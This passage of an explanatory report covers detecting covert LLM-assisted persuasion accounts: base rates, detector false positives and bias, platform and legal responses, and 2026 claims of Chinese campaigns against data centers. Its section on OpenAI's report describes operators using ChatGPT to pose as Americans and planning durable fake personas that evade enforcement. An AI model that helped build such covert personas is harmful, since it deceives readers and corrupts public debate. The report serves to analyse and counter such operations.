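Bayes' rule combines those numbers. In words, the chance that a flagged account is covert is the number of covert accounts flagged divided by the number of all accounts flagged. In symbols, with the upright bar meaning "given":

P(covert | flag) = P(flag | covert) × P(covert) ÷ P(flag)

P(flag) is the chance that the detector flags an account of either kind:

P(flag) = P(flag | covert) × P(covert) + P(flag | honest) × P(honest)

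Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 are covert LLM advocates. A detector catches 90% of accounts that use an LLM and wrongly flags 0.02% of the rest. If no honest account uses an LLM, the detector flags 90 covert advocates and about 20 honest accounts, so any one flagged account has about an 82% chance of being a covert advocate.

Now suppose 30% of the honest accounts use an LLM. The detector flags about 27,000 of them, and it is right to, because they do use one. Only about 1 in 300 flagged accounts is now covert. The table shows what happens between those two cases:

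| Honest accounts that use an LLM | Accounts flagged | Flagged accounts that use an LLM | Flagged accounts that are covert | Covert share with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110 | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| 1% | 1,009 | 98% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 9,099 | 99.8% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 30% | 27,077 | 99.95% | 0.33% | 0.33% |

As more people use LLMs honestly, a flag becomes stronger evidence that an account used an LLM but weaker evidence that it is deceptive. Even a perfect detector would barely improve the evidence of deception, because it would only identify LLM users more accurately, and nearly all of them are honest. Watermarks, which Anthropic now adds to Claude's text according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), have the same limit. Even a watermark that never misfired would mark Ruth's post whether she had argued with Claude for an hour or pasted in a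 draft that a lobby group wrote with Claude.

A flag can multiply the odds that an account is covert by at most 1 ÷ (the share of honest accounts that use an LLM). If 30% of honest accounts use one, the limit is about 3.3, which would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 300. To raise the chance further, an investigator needs evidence that honest LLM users rarely produce. A login record that is 80 times as likely for a covert account as for an honest one would raise 1 in 300 to about 21%. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would raise it to about 96%.

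How likely each explanation was before the evidence came in matters just as much. The five explanations for Ruth in the last section started out equally likely. That assumption would be far too suspicious for an account found by scanning the whole platform, but it might be fair if a former employee of the lobby group had named her first.

### Misreading the result

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, puts its false positive rate at roughly one in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*. That is the chance that Pangram flags a text written by a human, but an accuser needs to know the chance that a human wrote a flagged text, which can be different. Even that probability concerns only who wrote the text, not whether the account is engaged in covert persuasion.

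People also misread the percentage that a detector reports. As DeBoer (2026) points out in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, "100% AI" is an estimate of how much of the text an LLM wrote, and the confidence rating is separate. He describes an accusation against one of his own essays, published about a year earlier, by someone who had run a passage of about 300 words through Pangram. Pangram labelled the passage 100% AI with high confidence. DeBoer, who says no LLM writes or edits anything he publishes, then ran the whole essay of about 5,000 words, and Pangram labelled it 100% human, also with high confidence. When he cut the flagged passage into pieces, Pangram labelled some of them human.

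Nobody else can check whether deBoer wrote the essay alone, but the contradiction doesn't depend on his honesty. An entirely human-written essay can't contain an entirely AI-written passage.

The case also shows the danger of letting an accuser choose which posts to test. Ruth has about 1,200 old posts. If a detector wrongly flags one human post in 10,000 and its errors are independent, scanning all of them has an 11% chance of producing at least one false flag. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, at least one is almost certain. An accuser who publishes only the flagged post leaves out the most important number, how many posts the detector cleared. The rule for choosing posts should therefore be set before testing.

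### How common is LLM text online?

The 30% in the example was an assumption, and the true figure varies widely between platforms. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published the earliest large measurement in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*. They trained a detector and ran it on 2.4 million posts. The table shows the share it classified as AI-written at the start and end of their data, which stop in July 2024 for Reddit and October 2024 for the other two platforms.

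| Platform | January 2022 | End of the data | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% | 1.82% |
| Quora | 2.06% | 38.95% | 1.36% |
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.45% | 1.70% |

The January 2022 figures predate ChatGPT, so they are probably almost all false positives. Subtracting them barely changes the figures for Medium and Quora, but it leaves only about 1% for Reddit. On Medium, authors with at most 1,000 followers had the highest average share, 54%, and the share fell as follower counts rose. Ruth has a few thousand followers, so she is in a group that used LLMs less than new or obscure writers.

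Those figures are now history. The widely quoted 2026 figures come from an analysis that Pangram published on 9 July, whose key findings beSpacific's *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* reprints. PPC Land explains the method. Pangram's browser extension scans posts as its users scroll, and the analysis covers 1,002,627 posts seen by users who agreed to share their results. It counts each post once and leaves out anything under 50 words. The Decoder reproduces the shares that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated:

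| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

This analysis mainly found that one in four long posts is AI-generated. Ruth's tax arguments run to about 200 words, so the column for shorter posts applies to her. In that column, 9% of posts on X and 30% on LinkedIn were AI-generated. The same flag would therefore be stronger evidence against her on X than on LinkedIn. Reddit's low figure combines replies, 98.1% of which were human-written, with top-level posts, 11.6% of which were AI-generated.

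The sample is slanted, since people who install an AI detector may follow unusual accounts, and the company that counted the posts sells the detector. But Pangram's rival Originality.ai also found a high rate on LinkedIn, classifying 53.7% of 3,368 long posts from 99 influential profiles as likely AI, according to PPC Land. Most LinkedIn users post under their own names and tie what they write to their careers, so heavy LLM use there is poor evidence that an account is fake.

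Outside social media, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an open version of Pangram on English-language webpages for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* In July 2026, 10% of a random sample of 10,000 pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. Pew Research Center, which published the study, cautions that pages with a detectable date are not a random subset of the web. But it also cites a separate 2026 study that found 35% of newly published websites contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text.

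These figures all count posts or pages, but the example depends on the share of honest accounts that use an LLM. That share is probably higher, because someone who uses a chatbot for one post in ten still counts as a user. About half of American adults say they use chatbots, and 24% use them daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. It is unknown how many of them post the output under their own names. Even so, honest LLM users almost certainly outnumber covert advocates by a wide margin on most platforms.

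### Innocent reasons for a sudden change

The drift, shared vocabulary and topic changes described earlier mostly build up slowly or affect everyone. But some innocent causes affect one person on a single day, so they can look like a takeover.

Translation is the clearest innocent explanation for a sudden change in an account's writing style. If someone stops writing in laboured English and starts translating from Polish, their sentences get longer, their mistakes disappear and their vocabulary changes overnight. A new job can also change someone's style, since a person who writes press releases all day may start writing personal posts the same way. An editor has a similar effect, whether it is a newspaper that prints the person's letters or a daughter who corrects their commas.

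Illness or disability may change how a person writes as well as how often. Someone who develops arthritis may begin dictating, and dictated text reads differently from typed text. In *Does Pangram Work on Substack?*, Karo (2026) tested transcripts of people talking in product meetings, and Pangram labelled two excerpts of 65 and 52 words as 100% AI-generated. Both are barely longer than the minimum Pangram will assess. Some transcription software also tidies speech with an LLM, in which case a flag would be partly right about the wording but would still lead to the wrong conclusion about the speaker.

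Suspicion of AI use can change how people write. Readers write to Tunguz (2026), an investor who blogs, to say that a post has a different tone from usual and must be AI. Tunguz now deliberately adds unusual punctuation to seem sincere. The readers may be right about some of the posts, but a stylometric test would register the new punctuation as a change either way.

Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, studied this reaction in an experiment. Each participant edited a news article to make it read as more convincingly human, then passed it to the next person, who had to distinguish it from an imaginary LLM that had learned the previous edits. Participants believed they could find improvements in every round. Their vocabulary became steadily less varied, while the complexity of their sentences hardly changed. Participants judged their own success, so the experiment can't show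 whether the edits would fool a detector. But StyloCPA, the change-point method described earlier, uses variety of vocabulary as one of the features for finding a new author. An honest writer who avoids words like "delve" so as not to look suspicious could therefore produce the kind of shift that StyloCPA looks for.

An investigator can't rule these causes out from the posts, but many are easy to check by asking. Other people can confirm, for example, that the account holder started a new job, had hand surgery or has a daughter who corrects their punctuation.

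### Whom do detectors wrongly flag?

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Most of the detectors flagged text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words in common combinations. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich these essays' vocabulary, the false positive rate fell to about 12%, so using an LLM made the essays less likely to be flagged.

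Newer commercial detectors seem to show much less of this bias. The study of American master's applications found no sign of it, but those applicants write good English, so the result may not apply to a recent arrival who posts in broken English. Critics still repeat the 2023 finding. Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes a newsletter about AI, told 404 Media that detectors falsely flag non-native speakers and neurodiverse writers, but the article gives no data for either claim.

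Social media posts are a harder test than essays. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, ran academic detectors on comments from 2019, when almost nobody could have used an LLM to write them. The table shows the share of comments that four detectors wrongly flagged on three Reddit forums:

| Detector | r/Democrats | r/Republican | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |
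|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62.5% | 40.0% | 72.9% |
| Binoculars | 15.2% | 14.6% | 21.4% |
| RAIDAR | 17.9% | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3% | 18.1% | 12.5% |

Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors slightly disfavour liberal discussion and may disadvantage Black and LGBTQ+ users. The Reddit results are mixed. RADAR and Binoculars made the most mistakes on the Black forum, while RAIDAR and Ghostbuster made the fewest there. The evidence is somewhat stronger for comments about LGBTQ+ people on the YouTube channels of CNN, MSNBC and Fox. Ghostbuster wrongly flagged 27% to 30% of those, compared with 17% to 21% of comments on the same channels in general. The audit included no commercial detectors, so it can't show whether Pangram or GPTZero has the same problem.

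The most useful result for Ruth's case is the overall false positive rate. Dutta and colleagues had set RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to flag 1% of human text in their original test data, but the detectors flagged 9% to 18% of real human comments on Reddit and 14% to 21% on YouTube. In the worked example, a false positive rate of 15% instead of 0.02% would mean that only 0.6% of flagged accounts were covert, even if no honest person used an LLM. A published rate describes the texts it was measured on, which is why Pangram reports separate rates for different kinds of writing (Emi, 2025, *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*).

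### What platforms do with a flag

In July 2026, the newsletter platform Substack added a detector that scans text on request, though people often call the result a label. According to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*, any reader can have Pangram estimate how much AI went into a post, note, reply or comment of more than 100 words, and only that reader sees the result. The detector works only on text published since the launch, so a reader can't use it to test Pangram on Ruth's posts from 2019. A Substack spokesperson told 404 Media that scans don't affect how the platform recommends posts.

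Writers can add a "How I make this" statement, report scans they think are wrong, and switch detection off for a post. Late to the Future reports that a reader who scans a post with detection off sees "AI detection unavailable". That message would be weak evidence that the writer used AI, because a writer who fears a false flag has the same reason to switch detection off as one who fears a true one. Readers may still take the message as an admission.

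Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, says the problem is a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get. The scan measures only what they get. *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature* (McPhee, 2026) quotes a writer who uses AI but supplies the stories, opinions and final judgement herself. She objects that "the presence of AI does not prove the absence of a human". The "How I make this" statement addresses the mismatch more directly, since it tells readers what to expect. A covert account could lie in the statement, but there would be a record of the lie.

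Fortune (2026) reports that LinkedIn added an "AI slop" button for reader reports and blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day. The company's spokesman on the subject, Srinivasan, says that using AI isn't always bad and that many people refine their thoughts with it. LinkedIn has said it will show AI-generated posts to fewer people. Pangram noted that its detector classified that announcement as AI-generated, though nobody doubted that LinkedIn meant it.

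### Forum rules and disclosure law

Forums have mostly had to choose between banning all LLM text and banning only LLM text that nobody has checked. r/ChangeMyView already banned undisclosed AI comments when the Zurich researchers ran their experiment there, but the rule did not stop them. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT answers within days of the chatbot's release. In May 2023, the company behind the site told its volunteer moderators to stop acting on suspected AI use in most cases, arguing that false positives were driving away genuine contributors. Many moderators went on strike, and the two sides settled that August.

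Wikipedia avoided much of that argument by choosing evidence that hardly any honest editor produces. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete an article quickly if it shows signs that nobody reviewed the LLM's output, such as a chatbot's message to its user left in the text or references to works that don't exist. The rule misses editors who remove these signs. Because the penalty applies to the article and not the editor, nobody has to prove what the editor intended.

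Disclosure laws cover less of Ruth's situation than their names suggest:

- **European Union.** Article 50 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024 with a start date of August 2026, requires disclosure when AI generates text published to inform people on matters of public interest. It exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, and the Act doesn't cover personal, non-professional use.
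- **California.** A 2018 law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It counts an account as a bot only if all or nearly all of its posts are automated.
- **China.** Since September 2025, platforms have had to sort AI content by strength of evidence. They mark it as AI-generated if the file's hidden data identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform merely finds traces.

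If Ruth writes about her own tax bill with a chatbot's help, neither the European nor the Californian law seems to apply to her. A lobby group that reads its drafts before emailing them to her could probably claim the European exemption. Advertising and election law determine whether the group has to disclose that it pays her, and the answer shouldn't depend on whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text. China's rule is the only one of the three whose labels show how strong the evidence is.

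### Matching the evidence to the response

A simple rule from decision theory gives the probability at which acting against a suspected account does more good than harm:

act if probability > harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Here "harm" is the damage done by acting against an honest account, and "benefit" is the good done by acting against a covert one. If wrongly accusing Ruth in public is nine times as bad as rightly accusing a covert account is good, the accuser needs to be more than 90% sure. If a wrong question costs one-fiftieth of what a right one gains, 2% is enough. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the rule shows why one flag can't justify every response. Each response also makes a different claim, and the evidence has to support that claim:

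| Response | Claim | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Private question | None yet | One flagged post of reasonable length, or a sharp change in style |
| Label on a post | An LLM probably wrote much of this text | Repeated flags from a detector whose errors somebody has measured on similar posts, and a way to appeal |
| Removal | The account broke a rule | Platform records of a sale, false identity or coordination, or plain chatbot residue where the rule bans unreviewed LLM text |
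| Public accusation | This person is deceiving you | Evidence from outside the text that others can check, published with the person's reply |

A private question to Ruth should ask about LLM use, because that is what the flag supports. Her posts are almost certainly LLM-written, so it is fair to ask, "Do you draft these with a chatbot?" Asking "Who is paying you?" assumes something that has a 1 in 300 chance of being true. There may be nothing left to explain if she says she uses a chatbot, but if she says she wrote every word, a later payment record or leaked draft would contradict a specific statement.

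Before applying a label, the investigator should test Ruth's pre-ChatGPT posts with the same detector, set a limit on false positives in advance, and keep "mixed" results separate from "AI" results. Epoch AI notes that companies can update their detectors without notice, so the investigator should also record the detector's version and the test date. Otherwise, if Ruth tests the same post a month later and gets a different result, she will have no way to tell which result was wrong.

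The best case for stricter standards is that errors harm honest people. A wrong accusation can do lasting damage to a reputation, as Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* points out, and an honest writer has no simple way to disprove it. Ruth can't prove that she wrote something alone in her kitchen. At platform scale, even private questions would reach many honest people, since asking all 27,000 flagged accounts in the example would mean questioning about 300 of them for each covert one. Writers also start to change their prose to avoid suspicion, and the people whom detectors have flagged most unfairly are often those in the weakest position to complain. On this view, nobody should name an account without evidence that would persuade a sceptic who had never seen the detector's output.

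The case for looser standards begins with the fact that platforms, banks and AI companies hold the login records, payments and prompts. If outsiders needed this evidence before speaking, every exposure would in practice depend on institutions that may not be looking. Proof that arrives in September is also too late to counter a campaign aimed at a council vote in May. Failing to detect AI text does harm too, as Chicago Booth also stresses, and the best detectors now make far fewer mistakes than those of 2023. Accurately labeling text as AI-written doesn't accuse anyone of lying. If Ruth's readers would care that a chatbot wrote her daily argument, they have an interest in knowing it even if she believes every word.

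Much of this disagreement depends on whether readers take "AI-written" to mean "fake". If they do, a label is as damaging as an accusation and should meet the same standard of proof. The early signs are discouraging. In *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*, Watkins describes using live AI labels on social media for a week and finding that he had stopped reading the posts and looked only at the labels. That is one reader's experience, but a fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the question by showing people the same post with and without a label and asking whether they think its author exists, believes what the post says and is being paid.

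Until someone runs it, the looser standard is easiest to defend for steps that a platform can undo. If Ruth's posts are flagged and start reaching ten times their usual audience a week before the vote, the platform could stop recommending them for two days while it checks her login history. If she has logged in from the same phone in the same town since 2018, it can restore her reach without having accused her of fraud.

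## How have accusations of fake support affected the debate about AI?

Accusations of fake support have changed how investors and national politicians talk about AI's critics, but they don't seem to have slowed the critics down. The best-documented example is the 2026 fight over data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Americans in dozens of states protested new ones, citing electricity bills, water use and noise, and several rich and powerful people replied that China was behind the protests. Somebody in China was running a covert campaign against data centers, but OpenAI and a university researcher each found almost no sign that it had an audience.

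### The accusations came first

In early May, officials in Box Elder County, Utah, approved Stratos, a planned 40,000-acre data center project, and hundreds of people protested. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the project's lead investor, said that his staff had examined IP addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. According to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story, he meant Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates. The Alliance's communications director said O'Leary had also claimed to have evidence of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. The Alliance's tax filings show revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in earlier years.

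IP addresses could hardly have supported the claim, because outsiders can rarely see the addresses behind social media posts, and an address in Utah would show only that the post came from Utah. Fortune (2026) reports that on 25 June O'Leary said he had "no evidence" of Chinese funding for the two organisations or for three people he had named.

Others made the charge more generally. The fund manager Gavin Baker said on the technology podcast *All-In* that there "might be a CCP-funded campaign", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said at an industry event that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". On 18 May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, published a report that tied Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American left-wing groups to the campaign against data centers.

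Masley checked the main reports in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*. He is a blogger who thinks the backlash against data centers is largely a panic, so he had no obvious reason to defend it. He found that much of the foreign money was European. The institute's figure of more than $2 billion covers grants from six foreign or foreign-linked sources to hundreds of American groups, mostly over ten years, for causes such as climate, conservation and health. Some of those groups later opposed data centers. The institute had also presented a letter from 231 organisations calling for a national moratorium as a sign of coordination. Masley found two organisations among them with loose ties to a pro-Beijing network.

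The reports reached Congress within weeks. On 4 June, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI director and two White House advisers to look into foreign interference. They claimed "strong evidence" of it, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*. Gizmodo (2026) reports that they cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute and wanted a briefing by 18 June. One of the advisers, the investor David Sacks, is a regular host of *All-In*.

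On 10 June the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate as well. Cotton accepts that Americans have valid concerns about energy costs, but he cites the $2 billion straight after alleging that the Chinese government funds a network of nonprofits linked to Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai. Readers who hadn't traced the figure would probably assume the European money was Chinese. Congressman Gooden (2026) sent the department another letter on 21 July.

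### OpenAI's June report

OpenAI published the first solid evidence of a covert campaign on the same day as Cotton's letter. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts mentioned earlier, whose users prompted ChatGPT in Chinese and posed as Americans.

The users asked for comic strips and short comments about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in a future year. The comments blamed data centers and AI for rising prices and warned that households would pay. Accounts that were likely inauthentic posted them on X with links to real news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction and, oddly, #datacentersuccess.

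The comments said much the same thing as American newspapers were reporting, and a fact-checker would have found little to correct. The deception was about who was speaking, which is how OpenAI defines covert influence. An AI-text detector might have flagged the comments.

OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, which falls short of showing that the central government ordered the operation. One of the work reports the operators edited with ChatGPT recommends building trustworthy "daily life" personas on Facebook, starting with lifestyle posts, keeping backup accounts, and anticipating enforcement so that accounts last. This is roughly a plan for creating accounts like Ruth's. OpenAI doesn't say how many such accounts the operators built, or whether any lasted.

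OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity. In the part of its report about the second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", it rated the reach as Category One, the lowest of the six levels on the scale it uses. It concluded that neither campaign had gained much authentic engagement. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign the operators had succeeded in interfering in it.

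### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August, X said its safety team had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, the posts covered strain on the grid and higher prices, and included cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense.

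Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who helped expose the "digital yard signs" network, looked for the accounts on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, he searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's own screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with zero engagement. Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and said that no real humans had seen the posts.

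His evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, since people can see a post without liking it. The yard-sign accounts got one like or repost for every 23 posts, although each reply drew several dozen views. At that rate, 90 posts would have drawn about four likes or reposts. Getting none suggests a smaller audience than the yard-sign accounts had, though some people may still have seen the posts.

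A search for one hashtag also misses any account that didn't use it, so the other 140 or so may have behaved differently. Each account that Linvill found had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X hasn't said whether all 200 did the same, but if they did, the whole campaign on X came to at most 600 posts.

Some of the posts in X's screenshots had already appeared in OpenAI's report, and Linvill considers the two operations "very, very clearly connected". The August announcement therefore added a large figure to what was already public about the campaign, and it shouldn't count as an independent discovery. X's post about the bots has 3.2 million views, an audience the bots themselves hadn't reached.

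### Why outsiders could check so little

OpenAI and X both have a stake in data centers, which OpenAI and the AI businesses of X's owner, Elon Musk, need to train and run their models. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told TNW that every report he had seen on Chinese data center propaganda came from a large technology company with a "vested interest". His claim is too sweeping, because smaller research firms have also published on the subject, but his advice to take such reports "with a pinch of salt" is sound.

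The conflict of interest weakens some claims more than others. OpenAI had little to gain from saying that the campaign failed, and it had to admit that the operators used its own product, so its finding of low reach is fairly credible. X gave no reach figures, named no accounts, gave no details of the link to China, and didn't explain what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. Linvill could partly make up for the missing reach figures, but he couldn't check the link to China, which depends on login records, prompts and work reports that only the companies hold.

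Platforms used to share more with outside researchers about the fake networks they found. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes that platforms removed the networks and often gave the data to these researchers, who checked what the accounts had done and whether anybody had noticed. The observatory published more than 70 such analyses between 2019 and 2024.

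On 26 October 2022, for example, Twitter released data on six networks, three connected to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the American midterm elections. Musk bought the company the next day. The observatory and a partner at the Atlantic Council published their analysis within a week. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes. The networks posted over a thousand times as many tweets as the 200 data center accounts would have at Linvill's rate.

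DiResta says the arrangement collapsed because congressional investigators and the journalists behind the "Twitter Files" portrayed contact between platforms, researchers and government agencies as a censorship conspiracy. By early 2024, X had largely left the system through which companies shared information about influence networks. The observatory found 81 China-linked accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified. The observatory later shut down under political pressure, and the State Department's centre for countering foreign propaganda lost its funding.

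DiResta is defending her own former work, and her critics would tell the story differently, but nobody disputes that outside researchers got a full dataset in 2022 and some screenshots in 2026. Having less data weakens both reassuring and alarming evidence. Linvill told NPR in June that his team hadn't found much, which could mean that there was little to find or that the team lacked the data to find more.

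### A fake audience and a real one

The fake accounts that did reach people may have had no political motive. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), pro-AI industry groups point to "Indiana Life", a Facebook page run from Bangladesh that has 44,000 followers and regularly posts about the harm data centers would do to the state. A similar page covers Kansas. 404 Media found that many of the AI-generated images on such pages had thousands of likes, and attributed the images to people who earn money from ads and links.

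Graphika, a company that analyses social media, reached a similar view after following the opposition across several platforms for a year. In WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, its analyst Dina Sadek says that Americans lead the online conversation. The two foreign exceptions she knew of were the Bangladeshi pages, which may exist only to make money, and a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that sporadically mentioned American technology companies. The radio news item *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026) reports that Graphika has also linked 119 inauthentic accounts on ten platforms to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese state-affiliated operation, but gives no figures for their reach.

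The industry groups admitted to Axios that they couldn't say how many of the foreign posts they had catalogued came from China. Their other examples included an account based in Africa that described water problems near a Meta data center in Georgia. The New York Times had already run a similar story. An account can be based abroad and repeat American news without being fake or spreading propaganda.

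In the largest analysis of foreign activity, the threat intelligence company Alethea counted about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, a small fraction of their AI coverage. It also found a Russian operation that had published two invented stories about data centers in Armenia. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) criticizes Alethea mainly for grouping fabrications with reposted American journalism. Alethea accepts that foreign actors often don't need to invent anything, and told Richards that claiming to measure impact "would be dishonest". It nevertheless warned that this activity, if unchecked, could stall permits and make projects too politically toxic to finish.

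Surveys show a large sincere movement. The wording of their questions matters, because some let people answer that they neither support nor oppose a data center nearby. The last column leaves those people out:

| Survey | Dates (2026) | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February–March | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | Early March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
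| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 61% | 14% | 81% |

The Gallup figures, from the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), look far higher than the first Annenberg result, but the gap almost disappears in the last column. TechRadar (2026) reports that by mid-August, a poll for the climate news outlet Heatmap found 75% of registered voters opposed. A year earlier, Heatmap had found voters evenly split.

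Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) is the most informative source because the center asked the same question twice. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) opposed local data centers. Opposition was highest among people under 30, and people who used AI heavily were about as opposed as people who never used it. Views of AI in general hardly changed, so the rise in opposition was about the data centers themselves.

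The 12-point rise came after the posts that Linvill found, all of which date from January. Also, 61% of American adults is well over 100 million people. If only one in 1,000 of them posts about data centers, there are more than 100,000 honest accounts, compared with the 200 that X found. At that base rate, "probably a Chinese bot" is a very poor guess about any one of these accounts.

### Is it worth exposing a campaign that failed?

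The accounts' low reach is partly a result of enforcement. Linvill thinks X probably suspended them before they could gather followers. The work reports show that the operators wanted lasting personas, and such accounts would have been much harder to find two years later. DiResta also argues, against her own side of the debate, that failed operations are still worth disrupting because fake networks shouldn't get time to build legitimacy.

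In FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, Ben Am and Crehan go further and call for sanctions on the contractors. They cite a 2022 campaign in which Chinese accounts posed as Texans to oppose rare earth processing plants. It also got little engagement, but it suggests a lasting interest in stopping American industrial projects. One advantage of sanctioning contractors is that nobody has to decide which American opponents are sincere.

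The exposure of a few accounts becomes a problem when people treat it as evidence about everybody else. DiResta says that politicians soon inflated 200 accounts in a larger network to 200,000 accounts manufacturing opposition, and compares this with the way some on the left blamed "Russian bots" after 2016. According to Masley, Donald Trump said of the backlash that "a big part of it is China". Alabama Daily News (2026) reports that the state's Republican candidate for governor, Tommy Tuberville, complained of "a lot of negative propaganda from China", while the Democrat, Doug Jones, proposed a one-year moratorium.

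The Bitcoin Policy Institute, the main accuser, has made a much smaller claim than the one that spread. Sam Lyman, who wrote its first report, told the Washington Free Beacon (*Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*) that China had magnified anger in "what is otherwise an organic opposition movement". The institute's second report, in June, described the opposition as mostly homegrown.

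The second report also contains the best evidence that a group sympathetic to Beijing affected an outcome. It covers 21 local campaigns in 14 states in which members of the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist-Leninist party, knocked on doors or attended council meetings. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the party helped lead a campaign that collected 20,000 signatures, and the county executive paused permits. Most of the other cases are less clear, since the party often joined campaigns that residents had already started. Masley adds that the report shows an overlap between the party's leaders and the staff of Singham's nonprofits, but not that Singham funds the party.

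These activists are real people who campaigned in person. By November, the distinction between real and fake support had blurred. Catenacci (2026) reported in *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center* that a nearby PSL chapter had helped a small Georgia coalition to block a project near Atlanta. The headline put "citizens" in quotation marks. Voters may well want to know about the party's help and its foreign sympathies, but accepting help from socialists doesn't make someone any less a resident.

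Local officials seem to have discounted the accusations. By August more than 500 moratoriums had passed, according to TNW, and protests had reached 42 states. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, was freezing construction in the state when X made its announcement. Asked on Fox News whether China was driving the concerns, Abbott said that it was trying to influence the debate, but that he had acted after listening to constituents. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant who used to work for Twitter, told Axios that anything Abbott and New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, agree on is probably not a Chinese psychological operation.

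### Charges against AI safety advocates and AI companies

The same reports also accused people who warn about the dangers of AI itself. On 29 April Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk, the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or its future. Two of the four experts, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, were prominent Chinese researchers on AI governance. The Bitcoin Policy Institute called the event "the culmination of an influence campaign", and Cotton's letter mentions it alongside the $2 billion.

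Cotton's description of the two men as Chinese government affiliates is defensible in Xue's case, since he chairs an expert committee of the science ministry and advises China's cabinet. But both men appeared under their own names and jobs, not covert personas, and the institute offered no evidence that China had arranged the panel or paid anyone involved. Sanders' own bill would also be a poor result for a Chinese influence campaign, since, as Masley points out, it would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, including China.

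Some critics of AI companies have been fake, though. From late 2025, a set of X accounts complained that a leak of their ChatGPT data had harmed their lives. OpenAI says there was no leak. The accounts were new, had few or no followers, and repeatedly amplified posts from the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI was investigating claims about itself, but it relied on public behaviour that others could in principle have checked. X had independently suspended the accounts.

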